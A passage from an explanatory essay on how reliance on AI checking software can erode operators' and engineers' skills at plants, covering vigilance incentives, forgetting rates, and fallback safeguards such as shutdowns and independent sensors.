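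If a manager lets staff skills decline, the cost may fall on the next manager. Caosun and Aral suggest tying part of a manager's bonus to the skills of their staff several years later, much as some companies delay or reclaim executive pay. A plant could measure those skills with its scores for catching deliberate errors, but managers might then train people for the test, so someone outside the department should choose the errors and change them every year.

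### Why vigilance gets more expensive

Even a skilled engineer has to make the effort to check the AI's work. Singh and colleagues report that Bastani and Cachon describe a "human-AI contracting paradox", in which paying people enough to stay vigilant becomes prohibitively expensive as AI becomes more reliable, so a firm may prefer less reliable AI.

A simple bonus scheme shows how this could happen. Suppose careful checking catches every error but takes effort that an engineer values at $5 a job. The firm can't see whether she checks, so it pays her a bonus for every job that goes well. If she skips the check, she loses the bonus only when the software was wrong. With one error in 20 jobs, the bonus must be at least $5/0.05, or $100, to make checking worthwhile. With one error in 1,000, it must be at least $5,000, and the firm would pay it on almost every job, including those she approved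 without looking.

No plant would pay that, and most don't need to. Engineers take pride in their work, and operators have their own safety at stake if a reactor overheats. The firm can also reward the checking itself. Suppose a supervisor picks one job in 20 at random, asks what the engineer checked, and pays her $100 if she can show it. She has the same incentive to check, and the firm pays an average of $5 a job plus the supervisor's time. This works only if checking leaves evidence, such as a short note on which equipment stays available while the pump is out. The paradox is therefore a better argument against paying for results alone than against reliable software.

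### Where the models could mislead a plant

Nobody has measured how fast operators and engineers lose the skills these models describe. Caosun and Aral's figures imply that a skill declines halfway to its new level in 2.3 years. Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026) write in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* that earlier research implies half-lives of weeks to months for unused cognitive skills. If training needs four months to take effect and half of a skill is lost in three months, the reserve rule requires a plant to start with twice the skill it needs. With a half-life of 2.3 years, the plant needs only 8 per cent extra. A plant therefore can't use these models to determine whether the cost of keeping a reserve would be trivial or prohibitive.

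A single rate of forgetting won't describe a whole job either, since people forget procedures faster than they lose a feel for the controls. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, models workers who copy more successful colleagues, and finds that a group's ability to return to unaided work depends on how fast people relearn, not on how fast they forgot. In the model, lost skill makes AI harder to give up the longer people have used it, and a period of low prices can leave them dependent on it after the price goes back up. The copying assumption fits plants poorly, because managers there usually choose the software. The difficulty of leaving is more familiar, since the accounting firm that dropped its fixed-asset software faced it too.

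Gan and Gan propose a study in which teams would get the software in a random order. Extra training could also be assigned at random, separately from the software. That would show whether the software causes a decline and whether practice prevents it.

The reserve rule also assumes people already know the checker has failed. Skilled staff are less useful if nothing prompts them to look, as with the stuck gauge at Buncefield. Gan and Gan recommend regularly testing the checker on new cases from current work, which could reveal a gradual decline. These tests would not catch a sensor that came loose an hour ago, so the plant still needs an independent reading or someone to walk past the pump.

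The simulation assumes that errors are equally common whether or not the checker works. In a plant, one event may both disable the checker and cause more errors. For example, a power dip could take down the scheduling software, trip several pumps and force the crew to rearrange the night's work, producing more errors when nothing checks them. A firm that used the average error rate would then keep too little skill in reserve. A requirement to catch a set share of errors would be less affected, although more errors would still get through.

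### When another safeguard costs less

Some failures require no reserve expertise. If the scheduling software is down for two days, the plant can postpone routine jobs and do only the urgent ones. Gan and Gan accept that a firm may need little or no human reserve if it can safely delay a decision, suspend the work, use another checker or get outside experts in time.

Shutting down can also be cheaper than keeping engineers in practice. Suppose an automatic shutdown costs the chemical plant $200,000 in lost production and is needed once in ten years. That averages $20,000 a year, half the cost of the practice programme in the opening example. The comparison changes if false alarms shut the plant down every month, or if stopping is itself dangerous, as it would be for a grid operator that cut off a city whenever its software failed.

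A second checker may also be a good investment, but only if it doesn't depend on the same data as the first. A separate sensor with a simple alarm might protect the plant better than a more sophisticated program that uses the first checker's data.

Staff can also become more cautious while the checker is down. In Gan and Gan's simulation, the organisation with the strongest checker catches 21.5 per cent of errors at the start of a failure if it wrongly flags 5 per cent of correct work. If it wrongly flags 20 per cent, it catches 50.6 per cent of errors without any extra training. The engineer with forty jobs, most of them correct, would hold about eight good jobs for a second look instead of two. The extra checks are a nuisance for a few days, but they cost the firm much less than months of practice.

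Each of these measures still requires some human skill. Someone has to recognise that a job can't wait or that the automatic shutdown hasn't worked. The crew also has to restart the plant eventually, though they usually have time to rehearse first.
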